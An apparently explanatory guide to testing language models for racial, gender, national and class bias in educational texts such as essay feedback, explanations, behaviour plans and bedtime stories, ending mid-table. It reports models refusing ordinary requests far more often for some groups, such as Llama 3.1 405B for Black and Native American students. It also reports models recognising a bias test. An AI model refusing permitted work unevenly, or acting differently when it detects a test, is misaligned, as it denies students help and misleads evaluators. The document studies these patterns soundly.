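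Feedback could reflect stereotypes even when it corrected a trivial error. GPT-4o told a Hispanic student to capitalize "I" to keep the English formal and correct, but told an Asian student to do so "to show self-respect and attention to detail". GPT-3.5 told a Black student that community service could empower "young Black leaders", and told a Hispanic student that cultural background might affect how the student saw "this discovery", apparently a rock formation on Mars. White students were more often told to leave out personal opinion and concentrate on facts.

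The word lists support Tan and colleagues' conclusion about extra praise and missing criticism, especially for Black students, whose feedback used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. But the researchers inferred this pattern from words and sample comments and did not count the criticisms each essay received. A count would be more convincing and would also show whether the missing criticism was about arguments or punctuation.

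The evidence fits less well with another of their conclusions, that the feedback assumed limited English ability in Black students as well as in Hispanic and Asian ones. This is plausible for Hispanic and Asian students, since "English" and "formal" are on both groups' lists. But "spelling", "grammar", "correct" and "formal" were all *less* frequent for Black students than for White students. "Polished" is the main word on the list for Black students that supports the conclusion.

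Tan and colleagues measured the size of the change by calculating what percentage of the feedback consisted of each group's 20 most distinctive words, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic. Each figure below is the estimated change plus the average for feedback with no race stated.

| Distinctive words for | No race stated | "White" stated | The group itself stated |
|---|---|---|---|
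| Black students | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic students | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Asian students | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

In feedback with 200 counted words, the number of words typical of feedback to Black students would rise from about two to about six. The relative increase is large, but a teacher would have trouble noticing it in a single set of comments. Some of the increase comes from the method, because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback they then used to measure them. Chance probably explains little of the increase, since there were 2,400 sets of feedback for each label.

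The middle column shows that stating that a student was White also made the words typical of other races more frequent, so any mention of race seems to push the models towards writing about identity. A test that compares only Black with White students would miss this part of the effect, so it needs a third version of the prompt that doesn't mention race.

How much of this counts as bias is debatable. The prompt asked for feedback that would best address "the student's needs" and then gave the student's race, which gives some reason to treat race as relevant. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback to a student can be desirable, and they cite a survey in which teachers wanted AI systems to respond to students' identities. Encouraging a student to use personal experience may improve a letter about community service. It is much harder to see how family or cultural background would improve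 an essay about Mars, or why any student should get less help with evidence.

When Tan and colleagues analysed the two essay topics separately, only 24% to 38% of the leading words for race and gender appeared for both. Many of the others were near-synonyms, so the themes were more stable than the exact words. The word lists should therefore not serve as a filter for other assignments, since a search for "powerful" and "respect" in feedback on a chemistry report could easily find nothing.

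Race may also affect the scores that chatbots give. In a demonstration for *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave a third-grader's essay a lower score and different feedback when "White" was changed to "Black" in the prompt. One example cannot show how often race makes the difference, especially since chatbots often give different answers to the same request.

### Easier explanations for some students

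*LLMs are Biased Teachers* tested whether models give some students easier material than others. In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations of a subject at different levels. In the other, it wrote its own explanation for a student described only by a label, such as "a Hispanic student", and was told to suit the student's "experience and prior knowledge". The prompt described neither, so the model could infer them only from the label. Three standard readability formulas estimated each explanation's US grade level.

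The bias scores were lowest for race and sex and highest for income and disability. To calculate them, the researchers took the average level for each label, subtracted the average for all labels in the same category, and divided the result by a standard deviation. The main score for a category is the average absolute value of these results.

The published formula appears to divide by the standard deviation of the group averages, so a category with small gaps between groups could score as high as one with large gaps. Suppose that one category contains two groups whose explanations average grade 9.9 and grade 10.1, and another contains two groups at grades 8 and 12. Each group is exactly one standard deviation from the middle of its category, so both categories would get a bias score of 1, although the second gap is 20 times as large. The scores can show that race matters less than income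 only if the researchers divided by the spread of the individual answers instead, as they presumably did.

A low bias score for race may be misleading for other reasons too. When choosing explanations, Llama 3.1 405B refused over 90% of requests about Black and Native American students, but fewer than 20% for every other label. The researchers removed the refusals before calculating the scores, so the model's bias score doesn't reflect them, even though getting no explanation is worse for a student than getting one at the wrong level. The models also often answered English prompts in Spanish when the student was Hispanic, and English readability formulas can't sensibly grade Spanish text.

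Readability formulas also don't measure an explanation's content. GPT-4o's explanation of border security for a Hispanic student suggested that the student might have a personal connection to the topic, an assumption it made for no other race. That sentence could be at the right reading level and still be a stereotype. The low scores for race therefore don't contradict Tan and colleagues, who found changes in wording and tone.

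Later work supports the finding that income affects difficulty more than race does. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment, using fuller student profiles and problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 20B. Income made a statistically significant difference in every model. GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.2 for high-income American students and grade 10.6 for low-income ones. Most comparisons between races showed no significant difference, though GPT-4o gave simpler mathematics explanations to one group of Hispanic profiles than to White ones.

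A student's college could act as an indirect cue to race. Explanations for students at historically Black colleges were 0.28 standard deviations simpler than those for students at Ivy League universities. Gupta and colleagues interpret this gap as a racial penalty, but the models may have been responding mainly to prestige, because the gap between community college and Ivy League students was almost as large, at 0.24. Comparing historically Black colleges with other colleges of similar standing would separate the effect of race from that of prestige.

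### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

All these experiments used general-purpose models. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed four AI teacher assistants that companies sell to schools: Google's Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. Part of the assessment covered behaviour intervention plans, which set out how a school will respond to a pupil's difficult behaviour.

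Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes a test in which researchers gave the Google and MagicSchool tools the same description of a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it 50 times with names common among White Americans and 50 with names common among Black Americans, half of them girls' names and half boys'. The plans for pupils with Black-sounding names recommended more punitive measures. For Annie, Gemini suggested calm, consistent responses to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's plan called for "immediate" responses and reinforcement for "desired behaviors". Kareem's plan called for clear expectations and replacement behaviours, and did not mention positive reinforcement.

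Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Chalkbeat that the problem was apparent only across a large sample, so the three examples alone are weak evidence. Lakeesha's plan is not obviously harsher than Annie's, and two plans for the same name could differ as much.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the results, but Google switched off the Google Classroom shortcut for generating behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it tells teachers not to enter pupils' names. Following that advice would remove the cue, but the advice is not evidence that the tool treats names equally.

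A repeat test that found no difference would not prove much unless it was large. Suppose a tool recommends punishment in 40% of plans for Black-sounding names and 25% of plans for White-sounding ones. A repeat with 50 plans for each group would find no statistically significant difference more than six times in ten. The companies may also have tested a later version of their own tools, or judged the plans by different standards. Chalkbeat does not report how many plans either company generated or how it compared them, so the disagreement remains unresolved. In *AI Teacher Assistants*, Common Sense Media advises avoiding AI for behaviour plans altogether.

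### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the star-student, essay-feedback or behaviour-plan tests on models released in 2026. Sparks notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (2026) that Tan and colleagues did not test the newest models of the time, such as ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gupta and colleagues' 2026 study also used older models.

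Research on stories has spread beyond American racial categories. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examined nationality, and *Insidious by Design* (2026) examined stories that models completed for South African names. In one case, the name of a researcher, Sioux McKenna, produced a romantic character. When McKenna repeated the prompt while logged in to her own account, the character became a South African education researcher, much like her. Information stored in an account can change how a model responds to a name, so a checker should run tests from a fresh account.

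*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how newer models treat race in education, though it uses ratings instead of written texts. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and two versions of DeepSeek, acted as school counsellors. The models read short descriptions of students and answered multiple-choice questions, such as how promising a student was or what kind of college would suit them. The researchers turned the answers into scores from 1 to 4 and compared each group's scores with those for "a student" of unstated background.

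Given almost no other information, the models rated Asian girls 0.36 points higher than an unspecified student in college counselling, and Black girls 0.37 points higher. They also expected Asian parents to be more involved. Hispanic boys scored 0.36 points lower than an unspecified student for extracurricular activities and 0.28 lower for gifted programmes. The higher scores for Asian students match the model minority stereotype, while those for Black girls contrast with the low expectations some human teachers have of Black students. As in the nine-model study of explanations, the largest differences were related to money. Low-income students scored 0.59 points lower than an unspecified student on plans after graduation, and affluent students scored 0.39 higher.

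The models varied a great deal. GPT-5.2 had the least bias, with no significant difference for any racial group. DeepSeek Reasoner gave higher ratings to students of every race, including White students, than to students whose race the prompt did not mention. Similarly, even the label "White" changed the wording in the feedback experiment.

A model can give two students the same rating and still praise one and correct the other, so GPT-5.2's good result does not show that it would write equally useful feedback for everyone. The ratings do suggest that race matters less when a model is given more information about the student. Across the six models, the average difference for racial groups fell from 0.15 points with only a label to 0.06 when the description included average grades and attendance. But extra information does not always help. Adamczyk and colleagues found that DeepSeek Reasoner's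 ratings stayed just as skewed when grades and attendance were included, and the older models that Tan and colleagues tested showed bias even with the student's whole essay.

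## How gender combines with nationality and race

Some of the results for racial groups concerned one gender. The models acting as school counsellors scored Hispanic boys lower than an unspecified student, and Latino boys had the highest role ratio in the star-student stories. Researchers use the term "intersectional" for groups defined by two or more categories at once, such as Latino boys or Asian women. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that treating gender and race as separate categories distorts the reality of groups such as Black women.

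### What separate checks miss

A checker could count how often White and Asian pupils lead the group in a model's stories, using equal numbers of stories about White boys, White girls, Asian boys and Asian girls.

| | White | Asian | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Girls | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Both | 45% | 25% | 35% |

Boys lead in 45% of their stories and girls in 25%, and the figures for White and Asian children are also 45% and 25%. These totals hide the fact that Asian girls lead in only 10% of their stories. If the effects of gender and race simply added up, Asian girls would lead in 30%, which is the White boys' 50% minus 10 points for being a girl and 10 for being Asian. The 20-point gap between that 30% and the actual 10% is called an interaction. Checking gender and race separately can also miss a pattern completely. If White boys and Asian girls led in 50% of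 their stories, and White girls and Asian boys in 30%, the totals for boys, girls, White children and Asian children would all be 40%.

The size of an interaction depends on whether effects are expected to add or multiply. For example, if an attribute is given to 40% of White boys, 20% of White girls, 20% of Asian boys and 10% of Asian girls, the expected rate for Asian girls is 0% if the effects add and 10% if they multiply. The same data show a 10-point interaction under the first assumption and none under the second, so a checker should report all four rates, not just the interaction.

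Checking combinations of attributes takes many more stories. Six nationalities and two genders make 12 groups, and adding two social classes makes 24. *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the number of groups grows exponentially as attributes are added. Measuring an interaction, such as a gender difference that varies by nationality, also takes about four times as many stories as measuring an overall gender difference with the same precision.

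Checking for gender bias alone can miss larger disparities that appear when ethnicity is also measured. In the stories about occupations in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), the disparity was about 2% for gender alone but more than 10% for ethnicity and for gender and ethnicity combined.

### Petite, resilient, vibrant

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 self-descriptions, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They looked for words that were significantly more frequent for a racial group than for White people, or for women than for men. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word had to pass both comparisons. These are some of the words they found:

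| Group described | Distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Asian people | heritage, smooth, petite, delicate, silky |
| Black people | strength, community, powerful, resilience, crown |
| Latino people | vibrant, heritage, family, passionate, dancing |
| women | delicate, petite, beauty, grace, hijab |
| Asian women | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, silky, golden |
| Black women | beautiful, strength, braids, resilience, grace |
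| Latina women | vibrant, beautiful, curves, curvaceous, rhythm |

"Hijab" is on the list for women in general, but it almost certainly comes from the descriptions of Middle Eastern women. "Petite" could likewise be on the lists for Asian people and for women only because of descriptions of Asian women. A word that seems to describe a whole race or gender may therefore come from descriptions of only one group within it. But passing both comparisons does not prove that race and gender interact, since a word that is somewhat more common for Asian people and somewhat more common for women could pass both.

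"Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and, less often, other women of colour. In a smaller test with stories, "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" were also typical of minority characters, especially women. This makes the tutor-training lesson harder to interpret. The lesson includes no Nigerian man, so it is unclear whether the model made Aisha Mohammed resilient because she is Nigerian or because it treated her as a Black woman.

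### Star students by race and gender

Gender and race can interact very strongly in the roles that models give to characters. Shieh and colleagues found that female characters in the models' school stories were generally more often the star than the struggling student. For White girls, the median subordination ratio across the five models was 0.25, or about four stars for every struggling student. For Asian girls in ChatGPT 4's stories, it was 172.6. A ratio that high is imprecise, but it clearly shows that the general pattern for female characters does not hold for Asian girls in that model's stories.

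Among the common names, gender also matters more for one race than another. Sarah and John have nearly the same ratio in the school stories, while Juan's is well above Maria's, even allowing for how rarely he is the star. The White names do differ in the work stories, where Sarah's ratio is 0.76 and John's is 0.30, so John is much more firmly in the stronger role.

### Sons and daughters in 35 countries

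The largest later studies combine gender with country instead of race. Muthukumarana and colleagues had 16 models write bedtime stories from one prompt, in which a narrator tells a story to a daughter or son and the family "descends from a rich culture in" one of 35 countries. The 12 narrators ranged from mothers and uncles to a family doctor. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of narrator, child and country, and the researchers then removed refusals and failed outputs.

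Based on published dictionaries, agency words were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, and communion words were 6.7% less frequent. In a 150-word story, that means about 5.2 agency words for a son and 4.8 for a daughter, and 6.9 communion words for a son and 7.4 for a daughter. These differences are too small for a parent to notice in one story. The differences were larger for words about assertiveness (18.9% more frequent for sons) and sociability (14.4% less frequent for sons).

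The direction was the same for all 35 countries, but the size varied:

| | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agency words, sons compared with daughters | Philippines, +0.4% | Iran, +16% |
| Communion words, sons compared with daughters | India, −1.6% | Japan, −13% |

These extremes exaggerate how much the country matters. If all 35 countries were identical, chance alone would spread their results over about nine percentage points for agency and eight for communion, judging by the margin of error for the whole set. The observed ranges are about 16 and 11 points. Countries therefore probably do differ, at least for agency, but the ranking of individual countries is unreliable, and Muthukumarana and colleagues do not claim that any particular pair differs. For some combinations of model and country, the direction reversed.

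The models differed more clearly. Overall, the ratio of agency words to communion words was 16% higher for sons. It was 49% higher in stories by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.5% higher in those by Mistral 7B, a difference that could be chance. Models with similar ratios also differed in their word choices. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons and about as many agency words, while Google's Gemma 3 12B used more agency words and about as many communion words.

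These differences are all small compared with the racial role ratios. Agency words are 1.085 times as frequent for sons as for daughters, whereas Juan is the struggling student 184 times as often as the star. The contrast is partly due to what the researchers counted. Nearly every story contains some agency words, so their frequency cannot differ by a factor of 100, but a role goes to one character or another. The role ratios also come from 2023 models. Still, someone with time for only one test would probably learn more from checking who gets which role than from counting agency words.

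### What readers noticed

Three young engineers in Sri Lanka, all fluent in English, read 50 matched pairs of the stories and judged which story in each pair showed more agency, communion, ability and other qualities. They agreed fairly well, with scores between 0.76 and 0.80 on the four main qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their judgements matched the word counts well only for communion (a correlation of 0.67). The correlations for agency (0.25), family (0.12) and ability (0.04) were too weak to distinguish from zero with 50 pairs.

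The 8.5% difference is therefore strong evidence of a difference in vocabulary, but weak evidence that heroes in sons' stories do more. A girl who quietly repairs a boat may score low on agency words, while a boy who is called "determined" scores high. A newer OpenAI model that judged the same pairs agreed only modestly with the readers, so an AI judge would not have been a good substitute for them.

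Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference inside a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which represents a prompt as lists of numbers that change from layer to layer. From these numbers, they could tell with at least 99.75% accuracy whether the story was for a son or a daughter. They then replaced the numbers at the end of a "son" prompt with those from the matching "daughter" prompt, and vice versa, at three layers. They compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

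The swap had no detectable effect on agency or communion words in any of the 12 comparisons. The estimates were precise enough to rule out that it accounted for the whole difference between sons and daughters, but not that it accounted for a small part. The swap changed only the last position in the prompt, so the model may still have used the word "son" from earlier in the prompt. The experiment shows that a model can contain a clear gender signal at that position that does not control the stereotype.

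### Gender, class and religion in eight languages

Prompts for bedtime stories can also combine more than two categories. For *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 349,920 stories with three small models in eight languages. The prompts covered every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions, two social classes, three parent roles and three descriptions of the child (girl, boy or just "child"). One prompt was written as a request from a working-class Muslim mother in Egypt for a story for a six-year-old boy.

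Another model listed each main character's traits and the settings, and human checkers found about 86% of a sample of its entries at least partly supported. In both larger models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, words for caring and cooperation were more frequent in girls' stories in every language. Qwen's boys' stories had more words for intellect, especially in Arabic and Russian, while Llama's had more words for agency, especially in Japanese and Spanish. Qwen's settings also differed, with forests and rivers for boys and kitchens and gardens for girls.

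In Qwen's stories, "market" and "diligent" were typical for working-class families, while "creative" and "garden" were typical for wealthy ones. "Garden" was also associated with girls, so it is unclear whether "garden" or "market" is more typical for working-class girls. Researchers could use the stories to find out, but the published analysis mostly covers one category at a time, and Ouyang and colleagues leave combined effects to future research. The same problem affects "diligent", which Llama 3.1 8B used more often for Muslim families.

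The design pairs every religion equally often with every nationality, so only a sixth of the stories for Egyptian parents are for Muslims, and another sixth are for Buddhists. An average across the "Egyptian" stories therefore describes a mixture of families unlike Egypt's population. Anyone comparing nationalities should look at the realistic combinations separately.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, seemed almost free of gender bias, with scores near zero on every quality. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary. It used generic phrases such as "family values" for everyone, so few words could differ between girls and boys. It still linked working-class families with labour and Chinese families with hard work. Researchers should therefore check a low bias score against a measure of variety, such as the number of different traits per 100 stories.

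The Swahili results are weak for all three models because only 49% of the stories requested in Swahili were in Swahili. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 31%.

### When the prompt leaves gender open

All these bedtime prompts let the parent state the child's gender, but a teacher who asks for "a story about a bear" leaves the bear's gender up to the model. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) tested six models by having them continue a sentence in which one of seven animals announces a trip to a farm, kitchen, river or store. In 57.2% of the 23,800 stories, the animal was "it" or had no pronoun. It was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%, or about 19 males for every female. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male. Across all six models, more than half of the female animals were cats.

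About 1,300 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* had earlier continued a nearly identical sentence, but only about the river. They made 39.8% of the animals male and 13.4% female. In the models' river stories, 31.6% were male and 2.8% were female. The models gave a smaller share of animals a gender than the readers did, but 92% of those animals were male, compared with 75% in the readers' stories.

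Finkley and colleagues used only English prompts that mentioned no nationality or race, so their results cannot show whether gender interacts with either. The results still matter to an editor who replaces children with animals to remove national stereotypes, because the change may also remove most of the girls.

### Scripts in Hindi, Yoruba, Swahili and Hausa

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, a study led from the World Bank, that the gender a model chooses also depends on language. They first asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually performs 22 jobs and household tasks. A gender stereotype in one country did not always exist in another. Americans saw secretaries and hairdressers as mostly women, while Indians saw secretaries as mostly men and hairdressing as close to neutral.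 Only 30 of the respondents were American, but their answers about jobs closely matched official statistics.

Eight models then answered the same questions and wrote scripts for videos, podcasts and films about "an Indian person" or "a Kenyan person" doing each job or task. In the figures below, a script without a clear male or female main character counts as half male.

| Country | Language | Male share, direct answers | Male share, scripts |
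|---|---|---|---|
| India | Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| India | English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria | Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Nigeria | Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| Nigeria | English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Kenya | Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Kenya | English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| United States | English | 41.1% | 51.3% |

The direct answers followed each country's survey fairly closely, but the scripts did not, and the difference was greatest in Hindi and Yoruba. A school in Delhi that checked its materials only in English would find an even balance of men and women and miss the heavy majority of men in Hindi.

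The English scripts have exactly the same male share for all four countries, which is very unlikely for four separate sets of 5,500 scripts. The calculation probably used one pooled figure for all four. If so, the table supports an effect of language but cannot show whether "Indian" and "American" produce different results in English. The Hausa result may also be due to the wording of the prompt rather than the language. The published Hausa example asks for several Nigerian doctors, while the examples in the other languages ask for one, and scripts without a single main character count as neutral.

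More men did not always mean more stereotyping. The largest shifts were in jobs that the models' direct answers gave mostly to women. Cooks went from 16% male in the answers to 79% in the scripts of the five general-purpose models, and primary teachers went from about 7% to 38% across all eight. A male primary teacher goes against the stereotype, but the shift also leaves fewer women in a role where readers would expect to see them. Legislators and doctors were less often male in the scripts than in the answers. Reporting only the overall male share would miss these opposite shifts, and reporting only stereotyped jobs would miss how few women appear in Hindi.

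## Choosing prompts and collecting a sample of texts

In Hindi, eight models named men and women about equally when researchers asked who usually does various jobs and chores, but they wrote mostly about men when asked for scripts. Someone checking for gender bias could have passed or failed the same models depending on the prompt, so choosing prompts deserves as much care as counting the results.

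### Quizzes and stories

The quickest check is to look up a model's score on a published bias test such as BBQ, which consists of multiple-choice questions. But leading models now answer nearly every BBQ question correctly, so the test barely distinguishes between them, and the models in *StereoTales* still stereotyped people in their stories. BBQ mainly tests whether a model recognises a stereotype in a question, not whether it can write a story without one. Companies still use BBQ, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on it.

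Models can also recognise a well-known test. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use to time how quickly people sort words into categories. Five models sorted words such as "Steve" into "career" or "family", under instructions that either followed or reversed the stereotype. The researchers counted the tokens each model produced while reasoning, rather than timing it. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instructions went against the stereotype.

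That result concerns the effort of sorting words, so it is no reason to choose or reject o3-mini for writing lessons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned "IAT" 1,672 times in about 10,000 answers, which is more useful for a checker to know. Lee and Lai found that recognising the test did not explain Claude's unusual results, but a model may still respond differently to a recognisable bias test than to a teacher. An ordinary request for a reading passage is less likely to be recognised as a test.

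### Bedtime stories, personas and English exercises

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a short standard test predicts bias in longer texts. It uses 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male. In the standard test, a model receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and the researchers compare how likely the next word is to be male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl").

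The RUTEd evaluations, short for "realistic use and tangible effects", then used the same occupations in three tasks closer to real use. The models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to be an accountant, for example, user personas (short sketches of imaginary customers that product designers work with), and very short paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task, and the pronouns showed whether the person was male or female.

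Lum and colleagues calculated three scores. If m is the share of an occupation's texts about a male and f the share about a female, the scores are these averages over all occupations:

- neutrality: the size of m − f, ignoring its sign
- skew: m − f, keeping its sign
- stereotype: the share of texts that match the occupation's usual gender, minus the share that do not

Two hypothetical models with only two occupations show why the choice of score matters.

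| | Nurses who are male | Builders who are male | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Model A follows the stereotype for both jobs, while Model B makes nearly everyone a man. Their neutrality scores are identical, so the score alone does not show which problem a model has.

Results on the standard test poorly predicted results on the realistic tasks. Lum and colleagues ranked seven models on both and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated. The nine correlations (three scores for each of three tasks) ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. The model that looked least biased on the standard test was never the least biased on a realistic task. Results on the realistic tasks did not predict one another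 either, with average correlations of 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises.

With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The models also came from just two families, Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM, which are now old. The researchers treated the lowest score as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that made nearly everyone a woman would have ranked as the least biased on skew. Still, anyone who uses a quiz score to vouch for a model's stories needs evidence that the two are related, and Lum and colleagues looked for such evidence and found none.

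A school that wants to check reading passages should test reading passages, and test quizzes separately. Lum and colleagues say that even their own tasks cannot replace testing a teacher's intended use. The best prompts are probably requests that teachers have already sent. For more general tests, Lum and colleagues suggest drawing on collections of real chatbot conversations, such as WildChat.

### What each cue can reveal

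The next choice is how the prompt will signal a person's group, if at all.

| Cue | Example | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "a Nigerian pupil" | how the model treats a category it cannot miss | may overstate what happens in ordinary use |
| Name | "Aisha" | what happens when a teacher types only a name | also suggests gender, religion, class or age |
| Country | "a story set in Nigeria" | how the model depicts a place and its people | mixes scenery with character |
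| Intended reader | "for my daughter" | whether the model changes material to suit the learner | the change may be in tone or plot, not in anyone's traits |
| None | "a story about a star pupil" | who appears by default, and in which role | few texts about groups the model rarely chooses |

In the essay-feedback experiment by Tan and colleagues, names had weaker effects than labels. Names common among Black Americans still increased the frequency of words typical of feedback to Black students. Names that were not White or not male slightly increased the frequency of words typical of feedback to students described as unmotivated or as having a learning disability.

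That last result could mean that the models expected less of students with those names, or just that the names made the feedback warmer. "Great", "experience", "we" and "our" are on the lists for both Black students and unmotivated students, so warmer feedback would raise both measures.

If the texts don't differ between names, the model may have treated the groups equally, or it may not have connected the names with the groups. A checker can distinguish these possibilities by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which nationality it would guess for each name. Using several names per group also helps, since any one name may have associations of its own.

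A student's own writing can also act as a cue. Tan and colleagues found that some of the students' real characteristics had small but statistically significant effects on the feedback, while stated labels often had effects about ten times as large.

Only prompts that leave out the cue, such as the open-ended ones about star students and struggling students, show which groups a model includes by default. These prompts require a large sample. If a group appears in 2% of texts, only about 24 of 1,200 texts will include it, too few to say much about the traits the model gives its members.

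### Building matched prompts

To compare groups, a checker needs matched prompts, which are identical except for the cue. A publisher of reading passages might use this one, changing only the words in brackets:

"Write a 150-word reading passage for ten-year-olds about a [Nigerian] [girl] who does well in [science]."

The words that stay the same in every version of the prompt also affect the results. Because "does well" makes every pupil successful, this prompt can show whether the model attributes success to discipline, talent or family support, but not which pupils it would portray as struggling. Mentioning the girl's proud heritage would increase references to heritage in every group's passages and might hide a difference between groups. A version without a nationality is also useful because it shows what the model writes by default.

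Reading a dozen outputs before collecting hundreds can reveal problems with the prompt or the length limit. Lum and colleagues added "Once upon a time," to their story prompt because without it, a model sometimes discussed bedtime stories instead of telling one. They also capped personas at 150 tokens, which cut some off mid-sentence. This had little effect on pronoun counts, but a study of attributes would miss whatever the cut text said about the character.

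Researchers need to control text length because a longer text has more chances to mention any attribute. Suppose a model uses "disciplined" once per 500 words on average, whoever the passage is about. About 33% of 200-word passages will contain the word, compared with 55% of 400-word passages. If the passages about Chinese pupils are longer than the others, the model will seem to stereotype Chinese pupils as disciplined.

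For their stories for sons and daughters, Muthukumarana and colleagues asked for 100 to 200 words and accepted anything from 80 to 220. If a story fell outside that range, the program gave the model the story's length and asked again, up to three more times, then kept the attempt closest to the target. They also divided word counts by the length of the text. This procedure is sensible but has a small flaw, because a retry changes the prompt. If one group's stories need more retries than another's, the prompts no longer match exactly, so a checker should record the retries for each group.

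Settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, can also change the result. Muthukumarana and colleagues set the temperature to 0.85, while Tan and colleagues used the default of 1.0. At a temperature of zero, the texts from 20 repeats of a prompt may be almost identical, and so little more informative than one. Near-copies are worth checking for at higher temperatures too. Lum and colleagues checked 10,800 texts from Llama-2 by reading the groups that a program had marked as most alike, and found enough variety to trust their results.

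Many recent models can also reason step by step before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a word-association test in both modes and found that reasoning selectively reduced implicit social bias. The same may not be true of stories, but a checker should at least use the mode that teachers use and report which mode that was.

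### Refusals and failures

Some requests will produce a refusal, an empty reply or a text in the wrong format. Muthukumarana and colleagues planned 67,200 stories and removed 4,327 (6.4%) that were refusals, were missing, contained error messages or had fewer than 20 words. They left these out of the word counts. Treating them as stories with no agency words would have made any group with many refusals seem passive. They also left the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, out of their averages across models because it had produced too few usable stories.

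Dropping refusals is reasonable when they are rare and evenly spread. When they are not, it can hide the most important result. Suppose a checker requests 200 passages about Chinese pupils and 200 about Nigerian pupils:

| | Requested | Usable | "Disciplined" | Share of usable | Possible share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 200 | 190 | 76 | 40% | 38% to 43% |
| Nigerian | 200 | 120 | 48 | 40% | 24% to 64% |

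The usable passages show no difference between the two rates, but the model failed to deliver 80 of the Nigerian passages, and nobody knows what they would have contained. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible rates, which assume that none or all of the missing passages would have described the pupil as disciplined. A report should include both the equal rates and the finding that a teacher asking about a Nigerian pupil was eight times as likely to get nothing usable.

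Leaving out refusals can change the results, as it did in the word-sorting experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 21% of the requests, o3-mini 6% and Qwen3 8B none, and nearly all the refusals came in tests about Black and White Americans. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main analysis because they were much longer than other responses. Including the refusals raised o3-mini's effect sizes (standardised measures of the size of a difference) in the three tests about race from 0.72, 0.64 and 0.65 to 0.82, 0.82 and 0.78.

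About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instructions reversed the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when the instructions followed it. A single refusal rate for each model would hide this difference, so a checker should count refusals separately for each version of the prompt.

### How many texts to collect

Varying the publisher's prompt across six nationalities, two genders and five school subjects would give 60 prompts, and sending each one 20 times would produce 1,200 passages. Whether that is enough depends on the comparison being made.

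A rough formula gives the number of texts needed in each of two groups:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

A check needs about n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² texts per group to have about a four-in-five chance of finding a gap statistically significant, where p is the average rate of the attribute and d is the gap between the groups, both written as fractions. For an attribute with an average rate of 40%, finding a gap of 20 percentage points takes 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.04 = 96 texts per group. A gap of 10 points takes 384 and a gap of 5 points takes 1,536, because halving the gap quadruples the number of texts needed.

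Turned around, the formula shows what the 1,200 passages can and cannot detect:

| Comparison | Passages in each group | Smallest gap the check will probably find |
|---|---|---|
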